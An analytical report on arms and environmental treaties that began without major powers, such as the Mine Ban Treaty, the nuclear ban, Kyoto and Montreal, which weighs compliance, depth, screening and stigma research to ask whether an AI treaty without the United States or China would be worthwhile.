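# Arms and environmental treaties that began without major powers, and what their record implies for an AI treaty

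## Five treaties that began without some of the largest states

Five treaties on weapons and the environment took effect without some of the states that mattered most to them. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits antipersonnel landmines. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 prohibits bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons dates from 2017. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on industrialized countries' greenhouse gas emissions, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

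The United States never joined the first four of these treaties. China and India remain outside all three weapons bans and joined the Montreal Protocol late. This report calls such states major powers because their absence leaves a large share of the weapons, emissions or technology outside the treaty. The governments that organised the weapons bans were mostly middle powers, such as Canada, Norway and Austria, which have diplomatic or economic weight but could not dominate the field they wanted to regulate. What they achieved bears on the newer question of whether a treaty on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would be worth having if the United States or China refused to join.

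### How a state comes to be bound

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, usually in two steps. A state first signs the treaty and becomes a signatory, which means it has endorsed the text and should not act to defeat the treaty's purpose, but is not yet bound by its detailed obligations. The state then ratifies the treaty, normally after its legislature has agreed (in the United States, two thirds of the Senate must agree), and lodges the ratification document with the depositary, the office that keeps the official record. The Secretary-General of the United Nations is the depositary for all five treaties.

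A state can take decades to ratify a treaty it has signed. The Marshall Islands signed the landmine ban on 4 December 1997 and ratified it on 12 March 2025, according to the entry *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Canada signed and ratified it on a single day. A state that did not sign in time can still join in one step, by accession, as Finland did with the landmine ban in 2012.

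A treaty binds its parties only once it enters into force, and each treaty sets its own condition for that. The nuclear ban needed fifty ratifications and then a ninety-day wait, according to *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons adopted by the United Nations*, from the British group Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. Honduras provided the fiftieth ratification on 24 October 2020, and the ban took effect on 22 January 2021.

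Another kind of condition can give a major power a veto after negotiations end. The standard example is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) lists 178 ratifications for it, more than for the landmine ban. It is still not in force because its text requires ratification by 44 named states, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

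Once a treaty is in force, a state that has ratified or acceded is a state party, and every other state is a non-party. A state that joins later is usually not bound until some months afterwards. Lebanon, for example, acceded to the landmine ban on 1 May 2026 and becomes bound on 1 November. Parties can withdraw. Finland gave notice on 10 July 2025 and left the landmine ban on 10 January 2026, one of five European states that left within a few weeks of each other.

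Customary international law is the one real exception to the requirement of consent. When states generally follow a rule because they think the law requires it, the rule can become custom and bind states that never joined the treaty where it first appeared. Rutherford (1999), in *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions*, gives the example of the declarations of the 1899 Hague peace conference, including the ban on expanding "dum dum" bullets. But custom tends to form slowly, and a state that objects persistently from the beginning can generally stay outside the rule.

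### The consensus rule and the move outside it

Governments have two main UN-linked forums for negotiating limits on weapons. The Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 agreement whose members meet to restrict particular arms, and the Conference on Disarmament is a standing body in Geneva. According to Rutherford, both make decisions only by complete consensus. A 2005 UN legal opinion, cited in Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), defines consensus as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority", so one state can stop a proposal that all the others support.

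The CCW talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control, are a recent example of how the rule works. Most members wanted a binding agreement. At a review conference in December 2021, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed one, and the conference settled for a mandate to "consider proposals". When talks resumed in March 2022, Russia refused to adopt the agenda, saying that sanctions kept its delegates from travelling to Geneva. Delegates spent two of the meeting's five days on procedure and the other three in informal sessions with no official standing.

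States that are not major powers also use the veto. In 1997 Mexico led a group of non-aligned states that kept landmines off the agenda of the Conference on Disarmament, partly because the group wanted nuclear disarmament to come first and partly because Mexico expected a ban to move faster elsewhere.

Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons and wants states to leave the CCW to get one, so its account dwells on the forum's failures. But the consensus rule became normal during the Cold War, Rutherford notes, so that conferences would not leave out a large ideological or regional bloc. When a consensus forum adopts a text, every major power taking part has at least acquiesced to it. States that negotiate elsewhere can write a stronger text, but they accept that some of the states they most want to bind will not be there.

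**Landmines.** The first group to make that choice did so after a CCW review conference ended in Geneva in 1996 with only tighter restrictions on mines. That October, 75 states that favoured a ban met in Ottawa. Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, closed the meeting by inviting them back at the end of 1997 to sign a treaty they had not yet negotiated. Canada ran the process with Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. It worked closely with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental groups that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997.

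Two rules took the place of consensus at the final talks in Oslo. The organisers allowed full participation only to states that had signed a declaration committing them to conclude a ban by the end of 1997, though others could watch. A two-thirds majority could also decide matters of substance. Nobody called a vote, but Rutherford argues that the possibility of a vote was enough, since a delegation that wanted to weaken the text knew it would first have to find many allies.

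The United States did come to Oslo, with five demands that it presented as a single package:

- an exception for mines in Korea
- a later date for entry into force
- a change to the definition of an antipersonnel mine
- stronger verification
- a right to withdraw in a national emergency

The conference refused because its supporters wanted a ban without exceptions. Senator Patrick Leahy, the leading advocate of a ban in the US Congress, agreed with them. He thought a treaty that worked by stigmatizing a weapon could not hold different countries to different standards. States adopted the treaty on 18 September 1997, and 121 signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December. The United States, Russia and China did not sign. The drafters had expected major powers to resist the treaty and planned to offset that resistance with the support of many smaller states. They included only minimal verification,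 in part so that fear of inspections would not put those smaller states off.

The Ottawa process resembles the 1899 Hague conference less than Rutherford suggests when he presents it as a revival. Both voted by majority and met opposition from major powers, but by his figures at least 89 per cent of the participating states signed each of the Hague declarations. The holdouts he names are the United States and Britain, which wanted to keep using expanding bullets in colonial wars. Germany objected at first and then signed all three declarations. In 1997, three of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council did not sign a ban on a weapon they held in quantity.

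**Cluster munitions.** Norway used the same method ten years later. In 2006, a few months after Israel had used cluster munitions widely in Lebanon, several CCW members blocked a proposal to negotiate on the weapon. On the last day of the CCW conference, Norway announced that it would start its own talks. Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru joined it in organising them. In Oslo in February 2007, forty-six states endorsed the aim of a ban, and meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington followed.

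This time the organisers wrote the drafts themselves and took suggestions after each round, instead of following the usual UN practice of carrying every competing version forward in brackets. The Wellington meeting produced a declaration that states had to endorse to take part in the final conference. In Dublin, on 30 May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions without a vote. They included producers and stockpilers of the weapon, but the United States, Russia and China again stayed out. Producers outside the convention today include India, Pakistan, Israel and Brazil, according to a list from the 2026 edition of the campaign's monitoring report, published by the aid group Humanity & Inclusion.

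**Nuclear weapons.** The third ban stayed inside the UN but moved to the General Assembly, which decides by vote. In 2013 and 2014 Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on what a nuclear detonation would do to people, and 127 states signed a pledge from the last one. In 2015 the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main existing agreement, failed to reach consensus on a final document. The Assembly then set up a working group, which recommended a ban by 68 votes to 22, with 13 abstentions. According to *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, a profile by the Washington research group Nuclear Threat Initiative, all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the working group and every vote against the recommendation came from a US ally.

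The same nine nuclear-armed states and most of NATO boycotted both rounds of negotiation in 2017. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the talks, and on 7 July the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to one, with one abstention. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, cast the vote against, which would have blocked the treaty under a consensus rule. Human Rights Watch attributes the speed of the talks, which took four weeks of formal sessions, partly to the opponents' absence. At the landmine conference, by contrast, negotiators had argued with a major power over the text.

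### The two environmental treaties

Kyoto took the opposite course, with a major power helping to negotiate the treaty and then leaving it. The United States signed on 12 November 1998 but never ratified, and in 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the protocol, objecting to its cost and to the lack of targets for developing countries. His decision nearly kept it from taking effect. According to the United Nations treaty record, the protocol needed ratification by at least 55 parties to the parent climate convention, including industrialized countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Without the United States, the group's largest emitter, the others could reach the emissions threshold only if Russia ratified. Russia did so on 18 November 2004, and Kyoto entered into force 90 days later, on 16 February 2005.

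China and India both joined the Kyoto Protocol in August 2002, but they had no emission targets. According to the UNFCCC's *The Kyoto Protocol*, the binding targets covered 37 industrialized and former communist countries and the European Union, and amounted to an average cut of 5 per cent from 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. The number of parties therefore overstates how many states had to cut emissions.

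The Montreal Protocol had the major industrial powers from the start. The United States, the European Community and Japan signed it on 16 September 1987, and they and the Soviet Union had ratified it before it took effect on 1 January 1989. The United Nations' *Protocole de Montréal relatif à des substances qui appauvrissent la couche d'ozone*, the depositary's French-language record, lists these dates. China acceded on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992, after the parties had agreed to pay developing countries' costs. The states outside the weapons bans already had the weapons, but China and India mattered in 1989 mainly because of the chemicals they might later make.

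### Membership in 2026

As of 30 April 2026, the landmine ban had 161 parties and Kyoto had 192, according to the depositary's latest figures. The depositary's record for Montreal lists 198. The counts for these two environmental treaties include the European Union as a party. The cluster munitions treaty's website, Convention on Cluster Munitions, lists 112 parties and 12 signatories. Vanuatu became the 112th party on 1 March 2026, the Pacific news agency PINA reported. The nuclear ban reached 73 parties in September 2024, based on the dates in the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, and the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* now lists 74.

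| Treaty | Adopted | In force | Parties, 2026 | Large states outside at entry into force | Large states outside now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | 198 | China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, South Korea | None |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 18 September 1997 | 1 March 1999 | 161 (Lebanon follows on 1 November) | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan | The same |
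| Kyoto Protocol | 11 December 1997 | 16 February 2005 | 192 | United States, Australia | United States, Canada |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 30 May 2008 | 1 August 2010 | 112 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Brazil | The same |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 7 July 2017 | 22 January 2021 | 74 | United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea | The same |

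Nearly all development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time, now takes place in companies based in the United States or China, two of the countries in the last two columns. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American; DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are Chinese; Mistral, in France, is the best-known developer elsewhere. An AI treaty without the United States would miss most of the leading developers, and one without China would miss most of their closest foreign competitors. If both stayed out, the treaty's members would be in roughly the same position as the parties to the nuclear ban, bound by rules on a technology that other states possess.

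## How much a treaty changes what its members do

A state that owns no landmines can join the landmine ban and comply fully without changing its behaviour. The number of parties to a treaty and their rate of compliance therefore don't measure how much the treaty has changed what states do. Critics of treaties that begin without major powers think most members of those treaties can comply without changing anything. Their argument grew out of a dispute in the 1990s about why states obey treaties.

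### Compliance and depth

The lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) took a more hopeful view in *On Compliance*, arguing that states generally try to keep the treaties they join. Officials have too little time to weigh the costs and benefits of every rule, so following an agreed rule becomes routine. Governments also help write their treaties, and years of negotiation can change what a government thinks its interests are. Officials, like most people, also feel some obligation to obey the law. Chayes and Chayes called their view a background assumption and did not claim to have proved it. They thought no statistical test could decide between it and the rival assumption that states break treaties whenever it suits them.

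They argue that most violations are not deliberate. A treaty's wording may be unclear, a government may lack the money or staff to carry out its promise, or the change may need more time. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known ozone-destroying chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries without the expertise to collect the figures, so the parties set up a group of experts to work out what help those countries needed.

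Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, called this the managerial school. They accepted its main finding, that compliance was good and punishment rare, but not its conclusion that punishment was unnecessary. States choose which treaties to write and join, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules that they expect to break. The paper compares them to school orchestras, which choose easier music when they rehearse less. A school board member who counted wrong notes at concerts might find no more of them in a district that had cut rehearsals than in one that had not, and wrongly decide that rehearsals were useless.

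Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth by how far its members must change course, compared with how they would have acted if the treaty had never existed. Nobody can directly observe what states would have done, so they suggest estimating it from conditions when governments signed, or by extending the trend of the years before. A treaty that requires a 30 per cent cut in emissions is deep if emissions were rising, and shallow if they were already on course to fall by 28 per cent. Shallow cooperation is high compliance with a treaty that requires little beyond what its members would have done anyway.

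Downs and colleagues then argue that deeper agreements need heavier punishment where each state does best by cheating while the others keep to the rule, as can happen with tariffs, arms and pollution. In their example, two countries would each charge a tariff of 100 per cent if they had no agreement. A deeper cut brings both of them larger gains, but the gain from cheating grows faster. The only deterrent in the model is that the other country will retaliate by raising its own tariffs. Two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a 5 per cent cut. A cut of about 37 per cent needs retaliation that never ends, and no threat can sustain a deeper one. The exact figures depend on the assumed benefits and on an interest rate of 5 per cent.

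If states would gain by cheating on a deep treaty, then a treaty they comply with even though nobody punishes violations is probably shallow. Several arms agreements fit this description. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at the numbers the two countries had already built or were building. The SALT II agreement of 1979 allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

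Downs and colleagues also looked at rules that became stricter. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged several times the legal amount, in some cases thirty times. New rules in 1978 required separate ballast tanks and let ports detain ships that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost an operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Better monitoring explains part of the improvement, as they acknowledge, because inspectors can check for separate tanks far more easily than they can detect a discharge in mid-ocean.

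The START treaty of 1991 is harder for them to explain. It cut American and Soviet strategic delivery vehicles by about 30 per cent and warheads by 40 per cent, though it had no provisions for enforcement. They answer that the old baseline no longer applies, because the Soviet political system that would have gone on building missiles no longer existed. That may be right, but it also lets them set aside the best counterexample to their theory. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined, but complain that policymakers know little about how to produce such changes on purpose. Campaigners for the weapons bans hope to do so with stigma.

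Chayes and Chayes had already answered part of the charge that treaties are shallow in 1993. A treaty can begin with modest demands so that many states can join, and become stricter later. The Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer required little more than cooperation on research and policy. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later with a 50 per cent cut in CFC consumption by 2000. In 1990 the parties agreed to end consumption altogether by that date, so measuring the treaty's depth in 1987 would have missed half of the eventual cut.

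This defence works best when the members include states with something to cut. The three weapons bans began with total prohibition. That is the deepest possible rule for a state with a stockpile, but it requires almost no change from a state without one. The bans have little room to become stricter, so they can deepen mainly by gaining members that own the weapon.

### Screening and constraint

The same problem distorts comparisons between members and non-members. If states join the treaties they already meant to obey, members will behave better than non-members even when the treaty has no influence on them. The most detailed argument over the size of this selection effect concerns a monetary rule, Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreement.

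A country that accepts the IMF's Article VIII promises, among other things, to let its residents buy foreign currency to pay for imports and other current transactions. The IMF does not directly reward acceptance or punish refusal, and a country cannot formally withdraw its acceptance. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons estimated that acceptance made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict such payments. She attributed this to reputation, because a government that broke a public legal promise would lose credibility with markets.

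Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, drew a different conclusion from the same data, which are yearly records for up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26 per cent of the yearly observations, compared with 76 per cent for other countries. But much of the change came before acceptance. Starting about four years before they accepted, the share of future adherents with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent, and in those four years their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already accepted. This is partly because the IMF usually urged countries to accept only after they had removed most or all of their restrictions.

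Simmons had controlled for measurable differences such as economic growth and currency reserves. Von Stein also wanted to control for influences that nobody measures directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets. Her model has three equations, each with a term for whatever the data leave out:

- whether a country accepts Article VIII = measured factors + μ
- whether an accepting country restricts payments = measured factors + ε₁
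- whether a non-accepting country restricts payments = measured factors + ε₂

A government committed to open markets may be both more likely to accept a rule against restricting payments and less likely to restrict them anyway. If so, the unmeasured factors that lead countries to accept the rule will be negatively correlated with those that lead them to restrict payments, and an ordinary comparison will include the effect of governments' earlier intentions in the treaty's estimated effect. Among countries that had accepted, von Stein estimated this correlation at −0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1, too strong to put down to chance. Among countries that had not, it was −0.34, which could be chance. Correcting for the correlation reduced the estimated effect of acceptance from 27 percentage points to 13. She concluded that the legal commitment had little constraining power apart from the factors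 that led countries to make it.

In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, a reply in the same issue of the journal, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argued that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. A government that takes public promises seriously will make only those it expects to keep, and will then try harder in a crisis not to break them. If governments removed restrictions early because they were preparing to join, that removal could also be an effect of the treaty. Von Stein had considered this possibility but doubted it, because restrictions became more common again after the year of acceptance, and countries that eventually accepted had differed from the rest long before.

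The statistical reply was more damaging. Simmons and Hopkins ran von Stein's model with both correlations set to zero, which switches off the correction for unmeasured selection. The estimated effect for a country one year past its last restriction was then 16 points, compared with 13 with the correction on. Unmeasured selection therefore explained only a small part of the fall from 27. The largest part came from a different way of allowing for the time since a country's last restriction. Simmons and Hopkins also found that one variable in the model predicted acceptance almost perfectly, and they thought this technical fault was enough reason to reject the estimates. But their point about time also makes the original finding less secure, because the estimated effect can halve when the model allows for time differently.

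They then used matching, which compares each country that joined with a similar one that had not. They followed each of 66 countries that accepted Article VIII over six years, from the fourth year before acceptance to the year after it. They looked for matches among 1,634 six-year periods in which a country did not accept. A match had to have the same average record of restrictions over the first four years and a similar estimated likelihood of accepting. They used openness to foreign capital, membership of the world trade system and democracy as outward signs of political will.

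Between 42 and 47 countries had a suitable twin, depending on how the authors filled gaps in the data. In the year after acceptance, those countries were 24 percentage points less likely than their twins to restrict payments. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 4 to 43 points, so the true effect could be slight or very large. In one typical matched sample, 66 per cent of the countries restricted payments in the year before they accepted, compared with 31 per cent in von Stein's figures. The estimate therefore applies mostly to countries that had to change their policies to comply with Article VIII.

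Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge that matching cannot remove differences that nobody has measured. Researchers studying human rights treaties have faced the same problem. Members often repress their citizens less than non-members do, but researchers often attribute the gap to the kind of state that joins.

The Article VIII evidence suggests a good deal of screening and some additional constraint, though the size of that constraint is very uncertain. The evidence applies only loosely to weapons bans, because investors can move their money when a government breaks its currency commitments, and no penalty for breaking a landmine ban is as quick or as certain.

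### How many states will join a deep treaty

The economist Scott Barrett studied how many states would join a treaty, rather than whether members comply. In his 1994 model of self-enforcing agreements, no authority can compel a state to take part, so a treaty lasts only if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

In a simple model, 100 identical states can each cut their pollution. Cutting costs a state 10 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 3. No state will act alone, since it would pay 10 to gain 3. If all 100 cut, each receives 300 and pays 10, so the world gains 29,000. If only the *k* members of a treaty cut, each member gains 3*k* − 10 and each outsider gains 3*k*.

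| Members | Each member's net gain | Each outsider's gain | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 870 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 1,160 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 1,450 |
| 100 | 290 | none outside | 29,000 |

Three members would each lose by cutting, so a treaty among three collapses. With four members, each gains 2 after costs. If one left, the other three would stop cutting and the leaver would lose its 2, so all four stay. A fifth state would gain 5 inside the treaty, but it already receives 12 outside, so it stays out. The only stable treaty therefore has four members, and the world's total net gain is 1,160 of a possible 29,000, or 4 per cent.

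High membership can also mean that a treaty has little to offer. If each cut cost 290 instead of 10, the stable treaty would, by the same reasoning, have 97 members, but full cooperation would be worth only 1,000 to the whole world.

In this example, a wide, shallow treaty can do better than a narrow, deep one if states lose a little by staying out. Suppose a treaty requires only a fraction of the full cut, with costs and benefits reduced in proportion. At full depth, a state that stays out while everyone else joins saves 10 and loses the 3 that its own cut would have brought it, a net gain of 7. At 7 per cent of full depth, the net gain is 0.49. If a state would also lose 0.5 by staying out, through embarrassment or reduced trade, all 100 would prefer to be members. The world would gain 2,030, more than four states achieve by making the full cut.

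The result depends on the penalty for staying out. If it were only 0.1, a treaty that kept all 100 states could require about 1.4 per cent of the full cut. That treaty would be worth roughly 400, less than the four-member treaty. With no penalty, a treaty of all 100 states would unravel however little it required. Barrett later wrote about raising the penalty through trade restrictions, and his main example is the Montreal Protocol.

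Downs and colleagues suggest that a regime could admit only states that will rarely need to break its rules, and then set and enforce a higher standard among them. They think this may be why many deep agreements have few members. They say they do not know whether governments must choose between solving a problem and building a wide community of states.

The model fits some of the five treaties better than others. It assumes that every state benefits equally from each state's action, which is roughly true for the ozone layer and the climate. But much of the benefit of giving up landmines goes to the civilians and soldiers who would otherwise step on them, often in the country that laid them. A government may have good reason to give up mines even if its neighbours do not. The model also assumes that states are identical. In practice, a few states can hold most of the world's stock of a weapon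 or produce most of a pollutant, so which states join matters more than how many do.

### What the members of the five treaties had to give up

One rough test of the critique is how much of the regulated weapon or activity the members accounted for when each treaty began. For the environmental treaties, the conditions for entry into force set a minimum for that share. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only when its members represented at least two thirds of estimated 1986 world consumption of the controlled chemicals. For landmines and cluster munitions, the share can be estimated only roughly, because several of the largest owners have published little about their stocks.

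| Treaty | Members' share when it began | What it required of them |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | At least two thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986 | Halve CFC consumption by 2000, later end it |
| Kyoto Protocol | At least 55 per cent of industrialized countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, and a smaller share of the world's | Cut emissions by an average of 5 per cent from 1990 levels |
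| Mine Ban Treaty | A minority of stockpiled mines; the largest stocks were in China and Russia | Destroy stocks and end all use |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | A minority of stocks; the United States, Russia and China were outside | Destroy stocks and end all use |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | None of the world's nuclear weapons | Never acquire them, which nearly all had already promised |

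The critique fits the nuclear ban best. No member had nuclear weapons when it joined, and nearly all had already renounced them under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The ban did add duties, such as helping victims of nuclear testing and refusing to assist another state's nuclear weapons programme. But the fact that its members have not built nuclear weapons is no evidence that the ban restrains anyone. If the treaty affects nuclear arsenals, it must do so by influencing states that have not joined.

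A treaty can cover a large share of an activity and still be shallow, requiring little change from its members, because they may already have been reducing the activity. Under Kyoto, Russia and Ukraine received emission limits well above what they were emitting, so their membership raised the treaty's coverage without requiring them to cut. Downs and colleagues count even the Montreal Protocol as shallow. They quote Barrett's judgement that it "may not have increased global net benefits substantially" over what states would have done separately, and add that most of the reduction in CFC emissions came before ratification.

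That timing is weaker evidence than it looks. As Simmons and Hopkins argue about Article VIII, governments may act early because they expect to be bound. Companies that saw a treaty coming likewise had a reason to begin replacing CFCs before it took effect. And what polluters were prepared to do in 1987 is a poor guide to how far the complete phase-out that the parties agreed in 1990 went beyond what polluters would have done without a treaty.

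The total share for the landmine ban does not show how much members differed in what they gave up. Many had few mines or none and gave up little. Others destroyed weapons their armed forces had planned to use, so for them the treaty was deep by Downs and colleagues' definition. Finland had counted on mines to defend its long land border with Russia, and it destroyed its stockpile after joining in 2012. Its withdrawal in January 2026 suggests that the obligation had been a burden. The withdrawal also fits the warning about deep commitments without enforcement, since Finland complied until the military case for mines grew stronger and then left lawfully.

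## How a ban could affect states that never join it

The nuclear ban removed no warheads from its members, so its supporters defend it by pointing to the effect it might have on states that haven't joined. According to The Strategist's *Nuclear norms and the UN ban treaty* (2017), the treaty's main purpose is to stigmatize nuclear weapons and so push the states that have them towards disarmament. Campaigners hope the bans on landmines and cluster munitions will have a similar effect on the states that stayed out of them.

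### Norms and stigma

A norm is a shared expectation about how a certain kind of actor should behave, such as the expectation that an army will not shoot its prisoners. Stigma is the shame attached to breaking a norm. When a weapon is stigmatised, people widely consider it disgraceful to use or hold it, and that judgement hurts a government that does so even if no treaty binds it.

The harm a weapon does can't fully explain its stigma, since ordinary artillery has killed far more people than poison gas. *Broadening the Ban*, by Dauphinée, quotes Andrew Latham, who set out to explain why some weapons attract "a heightened degree of moral opprobrium" while others are treated as conventional.

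Governments also hold back for reasons other than stigma. One is the duty to follow customary law. A state that persistently objects to a customary rule can be exempt from it, but other governments can still shame that state. Another reason is concern for a reputation for keeping promises, which Simmons thought explained why countries obeyed the IMF's currency rules. A government that never joined a weapons ban has made no such promise, so evidence about reputation is of little use in explaining how outsiders behave. A government may also have no use for the weapon, and this explanation is the hardest to rule out.

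### From a campaign to a cost for outsiders

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the standard account of how norms spread. In the first stage, emergence, campaigners called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that a practice is wrong. If enough governments agree, a cascade begins. Other governments quickly adopt the norm, more to look legitimate, fit in with their peers and think well of themselves than because anyone has persuaded them. In the last stage, internalization, people stop arguing about the norm and follow it as a matter of course.

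Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely starts to cascade, or spread rapidly, before about a third of states have adopted it. Which states adopt it also matters, and they call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. About 60 states supported a landmine ban by May 1997, and twice as many signed one that December. Britain and France, which both produced mines, decided to support a ban in the middle of that year, and Finnemore and Sikkink think this may have helped to start the cascade.

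The 74 parties to the nuclear ban also make up more than a third of the world's states. But none of them is critical in this sense, and no nuclear-armed state has followed them. Passing the threshold therefore means little if all the states that adopted the norm had nothing to give up.

In *Reversing the Gun Sights*, Price (1998) explained how campaigners brought the norm against landmines through its first stage. They publicized the casualties, built an international network, and reversed the burden of proof, so that a government had to explain in public why it needed mines. They also "grafted" the new rule onto older ones, especially the rule that armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, and onto existing revulsion at chemical weapons.

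*From Landmines to Algorithms* (Kamnerdrat, 2026) describes some of the work this took. Governments had controlled most of the military information about mines until groups such as the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and Human Rights Watch published their own assessments, which questioned whether mines had much tactical value. Physicians for Human Rights and Human Rights Watch used field data from Cambodia to show that most of the victims were civilians, and presented mines as a public health problem.

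Advocates of the nuclear ban extend this account to states that refuse to join. As Considine explains, they don't expect nuclear-armed states or their allies to sign at first, but they think the norm against possession will strengthen as more states join, until it influences even the holdouts.

The political scientist Adam Bower has made the fullest academic case that a ban can affect states that never join it. In *Norms without the great powers*, Bower (2015) argues that a treaty is part of a wider system of laws and expectations that also includes states outside the treaty. The United States, Russia and China rejected the landmine ban, but they accept the older rule about distinguishing civilians from combatants. They therefore can't easily dismiss the ban as irrelevant to them, and have to argue that their mines are compatible with the older rule.

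This lets campaigners use what Bower, in *Entrapping Gulliver*, calls rhetorical entrapment. An official says that the government cares about civilian casualties. Campaigners and sympathetic legislators point out that the government's policy on mines doesn't match that statement, and the government narrows the policy in response. Later arguments start from the narrower policy. Bower uses this process to explain why the United States, after years of opposition, announced in 2014 that it would adopt almost all of the landmine ban.

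### Five channels of pressure

Stigma is only one way a ban could make a weapon less attractive to a non-party. Some of the other ways would work even if officials felt no shame.

**Allied operations.** Members of the landmine ban must not help anyone do what it prohibits, so a military engineer from a member state can't help American troops lay mines, and commanders of a joint force have to plan around that. If this puts enough pressure on a non-party, it would likely stop using the weapon in coalition wars or remove its stocks from allies' territory, even if it keeps the weapon for wars it fights alone. If the pressure is weak, its allies would likely negotiate exemptions and the non-party would change nothing. The Convention on Cluster Munitions allows for either result, because it lets members fight alongside states that might use the weapon but requires them to discourage its use.

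**Export markets.** When a state joins a ban, foreign manufacturers lose a customer, whatever their own governments think of the norm. Production may stop if the exporting country's own army buys too little to keep a factory open. Stigma has a further effect only if the exporting country also refuses to sell to willing buyers outside the treaty. Otherwise, the ban has shrunk its market without changing its policy.

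**Investors and manufacturers.** Banks and pension funds in member states may refuse to finance companies that make a banned weapon, as some banks have done with nuclear arms makers, and a company with many other products may decide the weapon isn't worth the trouble. Textron's decision in 2016 to stop making cluster bombs is the usual example. The best evidence that this pressure works would be a company that gave up orders it could have filled, or had to pay more to borrow. A company that stops because its orders have run out is much weaker evidence. The pressure should be weakest where the state owns the manufacturer, as it does with most large arms makers in Russia and China, because private investors have little influence there.

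**Domestic opinion.** Voters and legislators can make it politically harder for their government to keep or use a weapon. Kamnerdrat credits Handicap International with rousing enough public anger about civilian injuries that France stopped insisting on the Conference on Disarmament and backed the Ottawa process. Because France then joined the treaty, the case doesn't show whether public pressure can restrain a state that stays out. Evidence of that would be hearings, election promises or legislation in a non-member state that cite the norm, followed by a change in policy. If polls showed broad disapproval of the weapon but policy stayed the same, public opinion would not be restraining the government.

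Governments outside a ban may also fear condemnation by other governments. Rutherford expected that states which didn't want to be isolated might give up their stockpiles, and that members of a ban would have a firmer moral and political basis for criticizing others. A government that fears criticism is likely to hide its use of the weapon, deny it, or claim that special circumstances justify it. Using the weapon openly, without an excuse, would suggest that it has no such fear. Denial is still weak evidence of restraint, because a government can deny using a weapon and go on using it.

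Major powers' efforts to stop new norms suggest that they expect at least some of this pressure. According to the Belfer Center's *Superpower Norm Suppression*, which describes research by the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons, the United States has often tried to prevent new global norms, usually by keeping them out of treaties. A government would have little reason to oppose a treaty that it thought would have no effect. But American officials may have worried mainly about quarrels with allies, so their opposition doesn't show that they expected to give up any weapons.

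### When the weapon is of little use

A non-party that doesn't use a weapon may be responding to stigma, or it may have something better. A government can be expected to use a weapon when

U > C + S

where U is the weapon's military advantage over the best alternative, C is the ordinary cost of using it, including the danger to the government's own troops, and S is the cost that the ban adds through all five channels. The figures below are invented. They compare a world with no ban, where S is 0, with one where a ban has raised S to 4.

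| Usefulness of the weapon | U | C | No ban (S = 0) | Ban (S = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 2 | 3 | Not used | Not used |
| Moderate | 5 | 3 | Used | Not used |
| Vital in a war | 12 | 3 | Used | Used |

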